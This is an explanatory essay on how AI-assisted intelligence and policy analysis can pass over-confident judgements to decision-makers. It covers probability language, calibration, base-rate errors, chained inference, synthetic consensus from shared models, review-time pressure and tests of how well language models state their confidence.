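# AI-assisted analysis in government and the risk of over-confident conclusions reaching policymakers

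## How analysis reaches a policymaker, and where AI enters

AI-assisted analysis is analysis in which a machine-learning system selected, translated, summarised, interpreted or drafted part of the material. Governments use it because they hold far more intercepts, images, reports and documents than their staff can examine. The results pass through analysts and reviewers to a decision-maker, the minister, official or commander who acts on an assessment and rarely sees the material behind it. The risk in this process is over-confidence, which means stating or holding a judgement with more certainty than its evidence or track record supports. For example, a shaky translation can become the basis for a firm statement in the final assessment.

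*AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. An analyst who uses AI delegates part of that work in turn, to a system whose reasoning is often harder to question than a colleague's.

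### From a minister's question to a decision

Suppose a defence minister asks whether a rival state will turn a newly built airfield into a bomber base within the next year. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) divides the British process for answering such a question into four functions: tasking, collection, all-source analysis and assessment, and dissemination. In practice the functions overlap, and analysts talk throughout to collectors and to customers such as the minister. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute.

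In tasking, a customer tells analysts what they need to know. In the United States, the request may come from the President, the National Security Council, the head of a department, a senior commander or Congress, according to *What is Intelligence?* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The analyst then has to find out what the minister means to do with the answer, because a decision to buy air defences and a decision to send a diplomatic protest call for different evidence. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* includes understanding the customer's decision in its first skill. A language model, software that generates text from patterns it learned in training, can break the question into parts and suggest signs to watch for, such as fuel storage or housing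 for crews. The minister and the analyst still decide what the question is. Hughes and colleagues warn that an analyst who frames it badly for the model may get irrelevant material back.

The next step is collection. Satellites photograph the site, an agency intercepts the contractor's calls, a case officer questions a source in the air ministry, and somebody finds a public tender for concrete. People choose the targets and recruit the sources. AI can then translate the material, identify speakers, recognise objects in images and summarise video. Hughes and colleagues cite an American estimate that such tools could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks like transcription and research. But errors at this stage become part of the record. If the software changes "resurface the runway" to "extend the runway", every later reader will work from the mistaken premise that the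 runway is being lengthened.

The next stage is machine sorting, or triage, in which software ranks or filters items to decide which ones a person sees. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, wrote that as of 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and mapping, took in 70,000 new data points per second. Nobody can read at that rate, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach the British standard that an assessment should draw on all relevant information. But sorting can also narrow what analysts see, a danger they compare to searching the same haystack again and again while ignoring the rest of the field. A filter trained on past bomber bases would rank hangars and fuel tanks highly and might bury the freight contract suggesting that the airfield is for cargo. Analysts choose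 the search terms and judge the results, but nobody reviews what the filter drops.

AI models also use one another's output. One model translates, another ranks the translations, and a third summarises those ranked highest, so errors can accumulate or interact. An analyst who receives only the summary has little chance of telling which step went wrong. Performance can also decline over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded in 91 per cent of cases as new data drifted away from their training data.

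At the analysis stage, a person works out what the information means. Under the Common Analytical Standards of PHIA (2025), the analyst must consider how complete, reliable and current the sources are, whether somebody is trying to deceive her, and which rival explanations fit. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that the British government created after the Butler review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons.) A language model can summarise the file, interpret a pattern or suggest explanations that she missed. It can also be used to challenge her judgement. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief proposes asking a model for the odds of an event and comparing them with the analyst's own. When he asked ChatGPT about a Russia–Ukraine peace deal, it answered "possible", at 30 to 50 per cent. Comparing odds is a reasonable way to start a discussion in the office,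 but the model's figure is little guide to the chances of a deal unless someone knows how often its odds prove right.

Drafting and review turn the analyst's view into a finished product, which is a reviewed written assessment for decision-makers rather than raw reporting. AI is moving quickly into this stage. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgements are the short statements that give readers the main points quickly, and a busy minister may read nothing else. Ellis added that the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but drafting and thinking are hard to separate, because choosing between "will probably" and "could" in a key judgement is a good part of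 the thinking.

Ellis also said that in 2025 the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, whereas Defense One reported only that AI generated it. Semafor's description would matter a great deal if it meant that no officer checked the text before release, but it could also fit a report that a machine wrote in full and an officer then reviewed.

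In dissemination, the product reaches the minister as a paper, a briefing, a map or a dashboard. AI can draw the graphics, tailor versions to different readers and answer their follow-up questions. Someone still has to decide which caveats to include. A caveat is a stated limit on a claim, such as a doubtful source, a gap or an alternative explanation. In The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes observe that the document usually leaves out the hypotheses the analyst rejected and the source biases she weighed. They would let customers query the recorded reasoning directly. The Cipher Brief contributor who wrote about data volumes also warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports.

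The minister then weighs the assessment against cost, alliances and politics, and decides. She may also have other advice. Commercial firms now offer AI-enabled analysis to political and military leaders, and this analysis may not have gone through an agency's review. When an agency does write the assessment, Hughes and colleagues make its analysts responsible for taking the AI's accuracy and error rates into account, no matter who ran the tool.

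This sequence may not last. In *Emergent Intelligence*, a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists expect collection, analysis and dissemination to run concurrently, with people overseeing AI systems and verifying their output (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025). They say this depends on substantial advances in AI. The change would remove some of the handovers at which one person now reviews another's work.

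### Likelihood and analytic confidence

In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who served on the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s, imagines an officer briefing on a reconnaissance photograph. The officer first reports an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact because the camera recorded it. He then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Only military aircraft are parked there and the support buildings look like those at known bases, so the evidence goes about 90 per cent of the way to proving it. Finally, he says the owners will "probably" lengthen the runway eventually and make the field part of their network of strategic bases. He has almost no evidence for this, and the owners themselves may not have decided.

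Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks an event or claim is. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. The officer's last statement has a fairly high likelihood but very weak support. Two analysts can also agree on likelihood and differ in confidence. Suppose both put the chance of a longer runway at 70 per cent. The first is reasoning from the terrain. The second has the construction contract, two independent sources and a photograph of survey markers, but has also heard of a budget dispute that could stop the work. A single good report might move the first analyst's estimate to 30 or 95 per cent, but would probably move the second's by only a few points.

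PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines confidence by how sound and stable the foundations of the likelihood judgement are. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. In the United States, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The first analyst should therefore write something like: "The runway will probably be longer within a year. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on terrain and logic alone."

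AI makes it easier to confuse likelihood with analytic confidence, because engineers use the term "confidence score" for something closer to likelihood. An image classifier may give the label "bomber" a score of 0.9, which is the model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. The score does not account for whether the photograph was recent, whether the aircraft might be a decoy, or whether the model was ever trained on images of snowy airfields. An analyst therefore cannot justify "high confidence" from the score alone.

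### "Serious possibility", and the scales that came after

Kent's interest in wording came from an embarrassment over an estimate his office issued in March 1951 on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty experts had worked on the draft, the Board had overseen the text, and an interagency committee had made the final revisions. The estimate's key judgement was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

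A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised him, because he and his colleagues had read it as considerably lower. Kent then asked the other members of the Board what they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. He found this more alarming than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The Board members had all approved the same sentence without agreeing on what it meant, and another round of review would not have helped, because each of them found the wording acceptable.

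Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of five expressions with numbers attached. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for matters on which nobody could give odds, and their first rule was never to modify the word. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though both governments have since adopted one.

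| US terms (Directive 203) | US range | UK terms (probability yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
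| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so exactly 20 per cent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely", while the British bands have gaps between them. The larger difference is in the middle, where the British scale has no equivalent of the American band for an even chance. A British analyst who thinks the odds are 50–50 therefore has no term for it. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have disliked the second phrase because it puts an adjective on "possibility", though the British yardstick at least attaches a number to it.

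PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a bare "55%" would look too precise. Defence Intelligence, the analysis arm of Britain's defence ministry, uses the terms from PHIA's probability yardstick in its public updates on the war in Ukraine. The terms only work if the writer and the reader both have the scale in mind. A language model drafting an assessment may not use them that way, because it learned words like "likely" from ordinary prose, where they have no fixed range. Instructing it to follow the yardstick can correct the wording of a draft but may not improve the underlying judgement of how probable something is.

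### Calibration

An analyst's track record shows whether her probabilities deserve belief. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. If she gives ten events an 80 per cent chance each, she is well calibrated at that level if eight happen and over-confident if only six do. One event can't settle the question, because things with an 80 per cent chance fail to happen one time in five.

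The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the analyst gives each of ten events an 80 per cent chance and eight happen, her score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. If six happen, it is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28. A colleague who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, so in the second case the analyst's extra certainty made her score worse than the colleague's. If she had said 60 per cent each time, she would have scored 0.24 and been perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not have been much more useful than the colleague's. A good score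 depends on telling likely events from unlikely ones as well as on calibration.

All of this works only on judgements that could turn out wrong. PHIA therefore says British analysts should give a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The imagined officer's forecast that the runway would grow "sooner or later" could never be marked false because it gives no date. Verbal probabilities must also be converted into numbers first, and "likely" on the American scale covers anything from 55 to 80 per cent.

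The practitioners in The Cipher Brief offer AI-supported record-keeping that gives a more complete record of analysts' judgements and preserves each one without later softening. They argue that this makes analytic accuracy measurable for the first time in history, which is too strong, because anyone who kept dated forecasts could already have scored them. They concede that recording judgements does not in itself make analysts more accurate, and that they have yet to demonstrate the approach over a long track record.

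### Where over-confidence can arise

Over-confidence can arise in the model's output, in the analyst's judgement or in the decision-maker's reading, and the remedies differ.

Overconfidence can start with the model. An image classifier may assign 95% confidence to the label "bomber" when such labels are correct only 70% of the time. A language model summarising an intercept may state as fact an engineer's guess that a runway will be longer. Testers can find these errors by comparing outputs with known answers or with the source text.

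The analyst can be over-confident even if every tool performed well. She may write "almost certainly" where the evidence supports "likely", or rate her confidence as high because three summaries agree, without noticing that all three are based on one report. Scoring her past forecasts would show if she tends to overstate odds. Detecting the shared source requires provenance, a record of where a claim came from and what was done to it, including by which model.

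A minister can misread a careful assessment. She may turn "likely" into "will" when she repeats it in a meeting, or read the key judgement and skip the sentence about low confidence. Asking her what odds she took from the text would reveal the misreading. Such a check happened by accident in 1951, and it showed that the planners had taken the warning to be weaker than Kent meant. Readers can therefore understate a judgement as well as overstate it.

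### Civilian policy advice

Departments outside intelligence use much the same chain. For example, a transport minister asks whether a congestion charge will cut traffic. Officials collect studies, traffic counts and thousands of consultation responses, sort them, draft a submission and send it up through senior colleagues, and the minister decides. AI can translate, rank, summarise and draft at the corresponding stages, and the same over-confidence can arise in the model, the official and the minister.

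The rules on stating doubt were written for intelligence analysts and do not automatically cover other officials who use the same methods. Directive 203 applies to the American intelligence community, and to parts of other departments only if the President, or the Director of National Intelligence together with the head of the department, brings them in. PHIA wrote its standards for the British intelligence assessment community. Government economists and statisticians often put ranges around their forecasts, so civilian advice is not always vague. But neither standard requires a civilian official who writes that the charge is "likely" to cut traffic to mean a probability of at least 55 per cent, to rate the strength of the evidence separately, or to keep a fully referenced copy for an auditor.

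## Theory: how a finding can gain certainty without gaining evidence

A judgement should become more certain only when new evidence arrives. As it passes through filters, translations, summaries and reviews, it can also become more certain because someone misread a statistic, forgot an earlier doubt, counted one source twice, replaced a disagreement with an average or ran out of time to check. These mistakes are older than AI, but AI makes them easier to make and harder to spot because it adds steps to the process and many people use the same tool. Unless a named source is given, the worked figures below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real system.

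### Rare targets

Suppose an agency runs a filter over 1,000,000 intercepted messages, of which 100 matter. The filter catches 95 per cent of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Messages that do not | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Analysts receive 10,094 flagged messages, of which 95 are relevant, so under 1 per cent of the flags are correct. Among all the messages screened, irrelevant ones outnumber relevant ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

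The filter is still useful, because a flagged message has about a 1 in 106 chance of mattering, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a message picked at random. An analyst who takes the flag as a reason to read the message is using it correctly. The flag becomes misleading when someone reports it to policymakers as evidence in its own right. If a draft says that a system with "95 per cent accuracy" identified a call about weapons, a minister will probably hear a 95 per cent chance that the call was about weapons. The supplier could truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy, because the filter sorts 989,996 of the million messages correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.99 per cent.

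Human checking helps less than one might expect. If the analysts who read the flagged messages are exactly as accurate as the filter and make their mistakes independently of it, they will accept about 90 messages that matter and 100 that do not. More than half of the messages that pass both checks will therefore be irrelevant. A third check of the same quality would leave about 86 messages that matter and one that does not. These figures assume that each check's errors are independent, which automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, makes less likely. If the flag makes analysts trusting enough to accept 5 per cent of the irrelevant messages instead of 1 per cent, fewer than one in six of the messages they accept will matter.

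Real volumes can be far larger. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the American financial industry's self-regulator runs algorithmic surveillance over 600 billion transactions a day. One wrong flag per million transactions would mean 600,000 wrong flags daily. LawAI also credits Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis programme, with letting 20 people do work that used to take 2,000, but this also leaves 20 people to sort the true flags from the false ones.

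The analyst never sees the five missed messages, so she may report "no sign" of a weapons shipment when the evidence is among the discarded messages. Spot checks are a weak defence, because even if she read 10,000 discarded messages at random, she would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five. A better test is to plant messages that are known to matter and count how many the filter flags, but this measures performance only on the kinds of message that somebody thought to plant. If the rival state has adopted a new code word, the filter might miss every message that uses it and still score 95 per cent on the test.

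The remedy for the false flags is simpler. Each flag should be reported with the share of similar past flags that proved right, about 1 in 100 in this example, and only the engineers should be given the "95 per cent" figure.

### Chained inference

Once a message has survived the filter, an analyst has to work out what it implies, and she usually does so in steps. Take the airfield again. A machine translation of an intercepted call suggests that a contractor will extend the runway. Suppose the translation is 75 per cent likely to be right. If it is right, there is a 75 per cent chance that the extension is for bombers and not cargo aircraft. If it is for bombers, there is a 75 per cent chance that they will arrive within a year. The chance that all three hold is:

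0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42

Each step is "likely" on both the American and British scales, but the conclusion is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

"Likely" can reach the minister without anyone exaggerating. The translation arrives on the analyst's screen as plain text, without the 75 per cent figure, so she takes it as given and judges that the runway is likely to be for bombers. A colleague takes her view as given and asks a language model for a summary, which states that bombers will likely arrive within a year. "Likely" is a fair description of the last step but overstates the certainty of the whole chain. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers without their uncertainty or reasoning can create a false sense of certainty. Here the reader would need to know the doubts from all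 three steps, which a summary without caveats leaves out.

Multiplying can also make the chance of bombers look too low. The 42 per cent is the chance that this story is true, but bombers might come even if the translation was wrong. If there is a 10 per cent chance of bombers when the story is false, the overall chance rises to 48 per cent. That 10 per cent would have to be about 22 per cent before "likely" became the right word on the American scale. An analyst who wants to keep the word should therefore be able to name the other ways bombers might come.

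The search for Osama bin Laden is a more realistic example of how to carry a doubt forward. Intelligence officers reportedly found his compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man they suspected was his former courier. The man had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) use this remark to illustrate the method, with their own figures. If the remark meant that he was working for al-Qaeda again, the chance that bin Laden lived in the compound might be 80 per cent. If analysts had misunderstood it, the chance might be 40 per cent. An analyst who finds the first reading twice as credible as the second should say 67 per cent, which is two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 40. If she forgot the second reading, she would say 80 per cent.

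Going back to an early step is often the easiest way to repair a chain. In the airfield case, a linguist could listen to the recording. If that raised the first probability from 75 to 98 per cent, the probability of the whole story would rise from 42 to 55 per cent, which is just enough for "likely". But nobody will think to ask for the recording without knowing that the translation came from a machine, so a record of the text's origin has to stay attached to it. The final sentence should also give the probability of the whole chain rather than of its last step.

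### False corroboration

A careful analyst will not rest an important claim on one chain and will look for a second source. Corroboration deserves its good reputation, as the odds form of Bayes' rule shows:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the rival has stored nuclear weapons at the airfield. A signals agency then reports that the weapons are there, and its report has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 5 to 19, a probability of 21 per cent. An independent report of the same strength from another agency raises the odds to 25 to 19, or 57 per cent. On the American scale, the second report has moved the claim from "unlikely" to "likely".

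Now suppose both agencies gave the same intercept to the same language model and repeated its reading in their reports. Given the first report, the second would have appeared whether or not there were any weapons, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of weapons stays at 21 per cent. A decision-maker who treats the reports as independent will overestimate that probability, and the error grows with every repetition. With reports from five agencies, she would put it at more than 99 per cent when the evidence supports only 21.

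Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies crisis decision-making, raises this danger in TIME's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor* (2026). The details here come from an aggregator's summary, Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will probably all rely on the same foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other tools run. Their assessments could then agree because they rely on the same models and overlapping data, and a president would take that agreement for strong corroboration. Yarhi-Milo calls this synthetic consensus.

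This is a prediction about how agencies will use AI, not evidence that any of them has yet produced a false consensus. The situations it covers also differ considerably in seriousness. If one agency runs the model on an agent's report and another runs it on a satellite photograph, the two outputs contain separate evidence but share the model's weaknesses, such as a tendency to classify ambiguous activity as military. The right answer then lies between 21 and 57 per cent. If the second report has a likelihood ratio of 2 once the first is known, for example, the answer is 34 per cent. Anyone who wanted to estimate that ratio rather than guess it would have to test how often the model's errors coincide on the two kinds of material.

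Buying different models may not solve the problem. Pravda.ru's *AI Consensus Fails Medical Fact-Checking*, a news item in an unreliable outlet, describes a study at the Higher School of Economics in Saint Petersburg that tested models on 108 medical claims. Three strong models agreed on 90 of the claims, but their shared answer matched the medical experts' label only 67.6 per cent of the time, which was statistically no better than one consistent model. If the account is accurate, the three models' answers were not independent. Their typical error, though, was to call settled claims "disputed", so the study is better evidence of shared mistakes than of shared over-confidence.

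Treating separate evidence as though it were shared is also a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both begin with a 5 per cent chance that a state will attack its neighbour by the end of the year. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 per cent. A combined estimate between 30 and 40 per cent would be too low, because each analyst would presumably have gone higher on hearing what the other knew. If the two discoveries are independent, Bayes' rule puts the combined chance at about 84 per cent. A reviewer who discounted every second report for fear of double counting would badly underestimate the chance of an attack.

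So she has to know what each report is based on. If every report names the original intercept or photograph and the model that processed it, she can count distinct origins instead of reports. For a very important claim, she can ask a linguist to read the original before seeing the model's version. According to Head Topics, Yarhi-Milo proposes designing AI as a benevolent antagonist that produces the strongest competing explanations and separates fact from inference. This could help against an analyst's fixed ideas, but it would do less against synthetic consensus if the antagonist ran on the same foundation model, because it could misread the same word in the same way.

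### Lost disagreement

In the spring of 2011 President Obama faced the opposite of a synthetic consensus, because advisers who had looked at much the same intelligence disagreed widely about whether Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser collect their estimates from published accounts of a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 per cent, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60. Most of those present seemed to be at about 80, and some were as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50–50.

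Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI system that merges the advisers' views into a single probability of 63.7 per cent. As Head Topics summarises the objection, this figure would look more precise but hide the disagreement, the assumptions behind it and the weighing of the risks of acting against those of waiting.

In the 2011 debate, the background to each estimate would have been lost. Morell had taken part in the assessment of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, which had made him wary of building on partial information. He thought the advisers differed because of their past experience, since they were "all looking at the same things". The team leader may have known better than anyone how reliable the intelligence was, but some colleagues suspected confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team", a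 group told to argue against the case. A president who knew all this could decide how far to trust each number.

The pooled figure also depends on choices that the reader cannot see. A plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 per cent. Changing the Red Team's figure from 40 to 30 lowers the average to 66. Leaving the Red Team out, on the grounds that it deliberately slanted its estimate, raises it to 78. Because reasonable choices move the answer by about ten points, the decimal in 63.7 is meaningless.

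Friedman and Zeckhauser nevertheless make a good argument for a single figure. A player wins a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns. In one urn, 40 per cent of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80 per cent are, but the player cannot tell the urns apart. The chance of winning is 60 per cent, and giving any other figure would mean treating one urn as the likelier pick without a reason. They argue that a range of probabilities likewise always implies a single one when somebody has to choose what to do now. Obama's advisers gave him the range of estimates and left him to weight them. His 50–50 fell well below the average, so in effect he leaned towards the least credible estimates. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the clearest approach would have been a weighted average with a separate statement of how much confidence people had in it. Bin Laden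 did turn out to be in the compound, but one outcome cannot settle which estimate was best.

The argument holds if everyone has seen the same evidence, a condition Friedman and Zeckhauser state themselves. Otherwise the average can be badly wrong, as it was for the analysts who knew separately about the arms imports and the air exercises. Disagreement is often the first sign that one person knows something the others don't, and software that pools their estimates without collecting their reasons hides that sign.

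The president also cannot judge from a single figure whether to wait for more intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore add the estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move within a given time. Their hypothetical cases all start with a 70 per cent chance that bin Laden is there. In one, waiting gains little because analysts have exhausted every way of learning more, and their estimate a month later is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In another, waiting could settle the matter, because collection has a 35 per cent chance of proving within the month that he is there and a 15 per cent chance of proving that he is not. There is a 50 per cent chance that nothing will change.

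AI systems already produce single-figure forecasts. For *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, The Economist asked RAND, an American think-tank, to put a question about Iran to its new AI forecasting system. The system gave a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have said. It had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs and outputs, though RAND customarily does so for government clients. A reader can't tell from the 20 per cent alone whether the system found a pattern the experts had overlooked or lacked a fact they knew. The reader may trust the figure anyway. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, points out that people tend to treat a risk with a number attached as better founded than one described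 in words, even when the number is a guess. The essay is about forecasts of AI catastrophe, and it approves of numerical forecasting in general.

In 2011, a short note could have kept both the number and the argument: "We put the probability at about 70 per cent. Estimates on the same evidence ran from 40 to 95 per cent. The lowest came from a team we asked to argue against the case, and the rest vary mainly because advisers disagree about how cautious to be after Iraq. We do not expect new intelligence to change this estimate much in the next month." A language model could draft such a note if someone had collected the advisers' written reasons as well as their numbers.

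### Speed

It takes time to replay a recording, trace two reports to one intercept or ask a colleague why she said 40. Suppose a review office has ten hours of reviewers' time and receives five drafts each day, so each draft gets two hours. If the analysts start using language models and the number of drafts triples to fifteen, the same reviewers have 40 minutes for each.

A cut in review time can have a disproportionately large effect on errors. Suppose every draft makes twelve sourced claims, one of which is wrong, and checking a claim against its source takes ten minutes. With two hours, a reviewer checks all twelve and finds the wrong one. With 40 minutes, she checks four, and if she picks them at random, she will miss the wrong one two times in three. The office used to release no false claims and now releases about ten a day. A real reviewer would start with the claims that look doubtful,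 but this helps less when a model has written all twelve in the same confident tone. The drafts still reach the minister with the same cover and stamp of approval as before.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that an analyst can now receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for approval to publish. The contributor wants agencies to redesign these steps without giving up rigour, and argues that validation becomes more valuable as information moves faster. Still, a manager with a long queue and an impatient customer will be tempted to shorten the checks.

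*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, calls this temptation a "time compression ratchet". Managers see AI produce a preliminary hazard analysis in minutes, so they cut the schedule, say from 40 hours to 24. The document does not show the hazards the engineers now miss, so the managers conclude the cut did no harm and make another.

AI can also free time for checking. Suppose an analyst used to spend eight hours drafting a paper and two hours checking it. If a model cuts the drafting to two hours and she still writes one paper, she has eight hours for checking. The same can happen in a crisis. If the assessment is due at 6 p.m. and the draft is ready at 10 a.m. instead of 4 p.m., the reviewers gain six hours.

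The reply holds when the number of papers and the deadline stay the same. It fails when the office uses the time saved to publish more, or when the customer moves the deadline forward because drafts are ready sooner. It also fails when the drafters save time but the extra work falls to a separate group of reviewers that hasn't grown. An office can tell which case it is in by checking whether its review hours per draft have risen or fallen. According to Head Topics, Yarhi-Milo expects speed to reduce scrutiny in a crisis. Head Topics also recounts a report that American aircraft were already airborne when someone caught a chatbot's error about a Chinese ship's cargo.

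Extra hours may not help much if the reviewer spends them on the wrong thing. In Siddique's model, an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards in a system, and the AI alone finds 65 per cent. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, it shapes what she looks for (a factor of 0.8), she spends most of her effort verifying what is already on the page (0.3), and she doubts any hazard that the AI did not list (0.7). Multiplied together, these factors leave her with about a sixth of her usual ability to find what the AI missed. With the shortened schedule as well, she and the AI together find 68 per cent of the hazards, fewer than she would have found alone. Giving her back the lost hours raises the total only to 70 per cent.

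The order of work matters much more in this model. If the engineer finishes her own analysis before asking the AI for gaps, the total is 90 per cent. If three engineers and the AI work separately and a lead analyst combines the results, it is 88. Nearly all of the remaining loss in the second case comes from blind spots that Siddique assumes the people and the AI share, which is also the weakness behind false corroboration. Comparing 88 with 68 is a little unfair, since the first figure assumes three people and the second assumes one. With three reviewers of the AI's draft, the same formula gives about 73 per cent. Siddique chose all these values as plausible and did not measure them, and missing a hazard in a robot is only roughly like missing a rival explanation for a runway. But the model does show how the reply about saved time could fail even in a well-run office, if the analyst uses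 her eight hours to confirm thoroughly what the draft already contains.

An agency could guard against this by having the analyst write down her own answer and odds before she opens the AI draft. Before adopting the drafting tool, the agency could also set a minimum review time for each paper, and then release only as many papers as its reviewers can check at that rate. It would publish fewer papers than the software could write, and some customers would wait longer for an answer.

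## Tests of the models: do they state uncertainty and keep caveats?

In the airfield example, the 75 per cent chance that the translation was right would have to come from the translation model or from a test of it. Researchers have run many such tests on language models with no analyst involved, using quiz questions, news forecasts, scientific papers and invented business data, but no classified material. The results are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake to expect than to how often an agency's own tools make them.

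### Stated confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signals of how sure a language model is: the probability it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), the figure it can state when a user asks for one, such as "I am 80% sure", and whether it hedges or declines to answer. A model with well-calibrated token probabilities may still state badly calibrated figures, or the reverse. An analyst using a chat window sees only the model's wording, so a supplier's test of token probabilities is weak evidence of whether a stated "80%" is reliable.

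Many of the tests report the expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90 per cent confidence and 50 at 60 per cent. If 70 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second are right, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

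Small models state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, got 16 per cent of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.78 for its stated confidence and 0.50 for its token probabilities. The worst failures came where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread over several answers, which is where a reader most needs a warning. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of about this size state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Because the figure hardly ever changes, it is useless to an analyst. This matters to agencies because small models are the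 easiest to run on a closed network.

Large models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two beat the human tester, but several others, despite reasonable accuracy, scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. An agency that picks its model from an accuracy ranking may therefore get one that is usually right but whose stated confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong.

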